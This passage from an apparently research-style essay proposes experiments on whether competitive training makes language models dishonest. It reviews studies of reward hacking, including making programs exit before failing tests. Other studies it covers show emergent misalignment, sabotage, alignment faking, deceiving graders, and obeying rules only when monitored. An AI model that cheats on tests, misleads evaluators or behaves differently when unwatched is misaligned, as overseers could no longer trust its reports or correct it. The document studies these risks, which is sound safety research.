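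Agents from every condition, the non-social control group and the starting model should all take the three tests. The experimenter should also vary whether the listener will discover the truth. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* used a similar manipulation to study generosity. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up more for other models when it learned that its choices would be public, while Claude Fable 5.1 behaved much the same either way. An agent that is honest only when a lie would be discovered is more concerning than one that is equally honest in both cases.

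The scoring has to count misleading omissions as well as false statements. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games* also tested its models as assistants that had a reason to hide bad news. Between the end of training on examples and the end of reinforcement learning, falsehoods fell from 47% of conversations to 31%, but concealment and evasion rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful conversations did not change significantly. A test that counted only falsehoods would have suggested that honesty had improved. Likewise, only one of the 392 main games in *Four Bridges* fell into the category for false statements, although 73% involved some form of deception.

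The test with a scorer needs an extra step, because an agent may be honest only as long as it expects honesty to earn a good score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this by training two copies of a model on invented documents about what its grader and its developer wanted. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while the developer's leaders valued honesty. In the other's, the preferences were swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

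The researchers applied this method to two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If competitive training widened this difference more than cooperative training did, that would be good evidence that competition makes models more likely to do what the scorer rewards instead of what the developer wants. But o3 became more sensitive to the grader during ordinary reinforcement learning, without playing against rivals, so a wide difference in competitively trained models would not by itself show that competition caused it.

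Cooperative training could have the same effect. Two agents that share a score both benefit from fooling whoever awards it, so they could deceive their evaluator while being honest with each other. Vaid's agents readily copied a teammate's cheat once it had been accepted. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning promoted deceptive signals even in cooperative games.

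### Does narrow misconduct spread?

The argument from competition to scheming assumes that a tendency learned in a game can spread to other situations. Research on "emergent misalignment" shows that this sometimes happens. In the original experiments, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

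Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking is more relevant, because its models learned misconduct through being rewarded. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for example by making a program exit before it reaches the tests it would fail. Anthropic gave models information about possible hacks, then trained them on coding tasks from its production environments. Models that learned to cheat also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims. Three measures reduced this misconduct: preventing the cheating, more varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that the cheating is acceptable.

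Later studies found less consistent effects. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. The models often learned to cheat, but broader misconduct varied between models and training runs. When the models learned about the hacks from a prompt, even the worst runs averaged only 4–6% across the tests of misconduct. In one run where the model learned about them from synthetic documents, it reached 65% on a test called Frame Colleague. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) averaged results over four or five runs per setting and found that cheating increased misalignment and inoculation prompting reduced it.

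In contrast, Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov found almost no broad misconduct in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*. They trained two open models on a wide range of coding tasks without telling them about the hacks. Both learned to cheat and did so in some new environments, but they scored about zero on Anthropic's tests of broader misconduct, apart from one test that Kimi K2.5 also sometimes failed before training. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks, not a general disposition. Yet both models did become broadly misaligned when they fine-tuned them on examples of bad behaviour, so the type of training seems to matter as well as the model. A commenter on the post says that other attempts to produce the effect through reward hacking failed and went unpublished, which would make the effect look more common than it is.

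Training a model to bluff may make it less likely to deceive in other settings than training it to cheat. A poker player that bluffs is doing what its trainers intend, whereas a model that cheats on a coding test is not. Rules that permit bluffing could work like inoculation prompting, by teaching the model that deception is acceptable in the game but not in general. The sales competition that El and Zou studied is closer to cheating, because their models made more misleading claims despite instructions to stay truthful. An experiment could test whether permission matters by training some competitive models in a game that permits bluffing and others in the same game with a rule against bluffing that the reward doesn't enforce. If only the models that broke the rule became less honest outside the game, the cause would be rewarding forbidden behaviour rather than competition.

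### Would the tendency survive later training?

Developers rarely release a model after only one stage of training. To test whether an effect of competition lasts, an experimenter should give the cooperative and competitive models the same further training in honesty, then repeat all three honesty tests.

Some evidence suggests that honesty training can work. In *Four Bridges*, an open model deceived others in only 6% of games after one form of this training, and adjusting the model's internal activity brought the rate to zero. But Casey and colleagues measured these rates in the same game, with no cues from an earlier competitive stage. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misconduct so that it appears only in certain contexts. The repeated tests should therefore include some that resemble the training game, such as a negotiation, and others that don't.

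Later training can even strengthen a tendency to scheme. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues gave an open model several traits that ordinary training might produce, including a strong drive to help users and a habit of treating rules as means to an end. They then rewarded it for following company rules that limited how much it could help. Every training episode included signs that someone was monitoring the model, so following the rules only under supervision earned as much as always following them. Before this final training, the model followed the rules an average of 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored than when unmonitored across three tasks. Afterwards, the difference was 43 to 95 points.

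A control model without the implanted traits showed no such difference in two of the three tasks after the same training. The reward alone was therefore not enough, and competition would matter mainly if it created such traits. The learned behaviour carried over between the three tasks, which had a similar structure, but not to an independent test of whether the model would mislead people to avoid being replaced. To see what competition adds, an experimenter could give cooperative and competitive models the same further training, then compare how they behave with and without monitoring.

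### Five possible outcomes

The table applies to an experiment on language models that includes the three honesty tests and has enough runs to detect or rule out differences that matter. "Capability" means skill at modelling others, including evaluators.

| Result | Change in one's estimate of the risk from competitive training | What developers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Capability only: competitive models are better at modelling others and equally honest | A small increase, since other training could still give them a reason to deceive | Competition is a usable way to build social skill, provided they test honesty again after each later stage |
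| Disposition only: competitive models are no better at modelling others but are less honest | A moderate increase, or a large one if they deceive the people who score them | Cooperative training is the better choice, because competition costs honesty and brings no extra skill |
| Both: competitive models are better at modelling others and less honest | The largest increase, especially if the dishonesty survives later training | They should avoid competitive training unless they can remove the dishonesty, and look for another source of the skill |
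| Neither: no difference that matters | A moderate decrease for similar models and games | They can choose on other grounds, such as cost and performance |
| Cooperative models are better at modelling others | A decrease if they are also at least as honest | Cooperation may offer more skill at less risk, but the more skilled models need the closer testing |

A difference in disposition should usually change a person's view of scheming more than a difference in capability would. Frontier models can already mislead other agents, as *Four Bridges* shows, so a little more skill may matter less than a greater willingness to use it. The reverse could be true for a weak model. The 2025 survey *AI Deception* attributes deception to incentive, capability and an external trigger acting together, so a gain in capability may supply the condition a weak model lacks.

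If agents trained to cooperate modelled others better than agents trained to compete, that would count against the claim that competition is the main source of social skill, but the skill could still be harmful. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) notes that the same ability can support both helpful behaviour and manipulation. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends prioritising advances that help honest communication more than deception, such as systems that verify what an agent says it has observed.

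Developers also have options other than competitive training and agents that always cooperate. An agent that always cooperates may be easy to exploit, which gives developers a practical reason to prefer competitive training even if it carries some risk. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that produced agents that cooperated with cooperative partners and defected against an agent that always defected. A full comparison should include such agents, since an agent can resist exploitation without deceiving anyone.

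### Why small agents can change the estimate only slightly

The agents in the ring game know nothing about developers, training or evaluation. Even if competition fails to improve their social cognition, it might improve that of a model that understands these things. It might also make a large model less honest without making it more skilled. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* cautions that other training settings might have affected deception where its own did not. That caution applies even more strongly when generalising from a gridworld to a language model.

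A trend found in one environment can also reverse in another. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 language models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, to please simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. Larger models exploited those users less when acting as a life coach (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when acting as a general assistant giving advice (0.81).

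A positive result would not show that scheming is likely either, because the other premises could still be false. Suppose someone starts with these invented probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier premises are true:

- Competition improves social cognition in large models: 50%
- The improvement extends to overseers: 40%
- Competition also creates an inclination to use it against them: 30%
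- The inclination survives later training: 50%

Multiplying these probabilities gives a 3% chance that competitive training leads to scheming by this route. Suppose the ring-game experiment has a 60% chance of a positive result if competition does improve social cognition in large models, and a 40% chance if it doesn't. A positive result raises the chance that competition improves social cognition from 50% to 60%, and the chance of scheming by this route from 3% to 3.6%. A null result lowers them to 40% and 2.4%. If there is also an independent 10% chance of scheming by other routes, the overall chance starts at 12.7% and moves to 13.2% after a positive result or 12.2% after a null one.

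Honesty tests on language models could change the estimate much more. If the results raised the estimated probability of a hostile inclination from 30% to 60%, the chance of scheming by this route would double to 6%, even if nobody learned anything new about social cognition.
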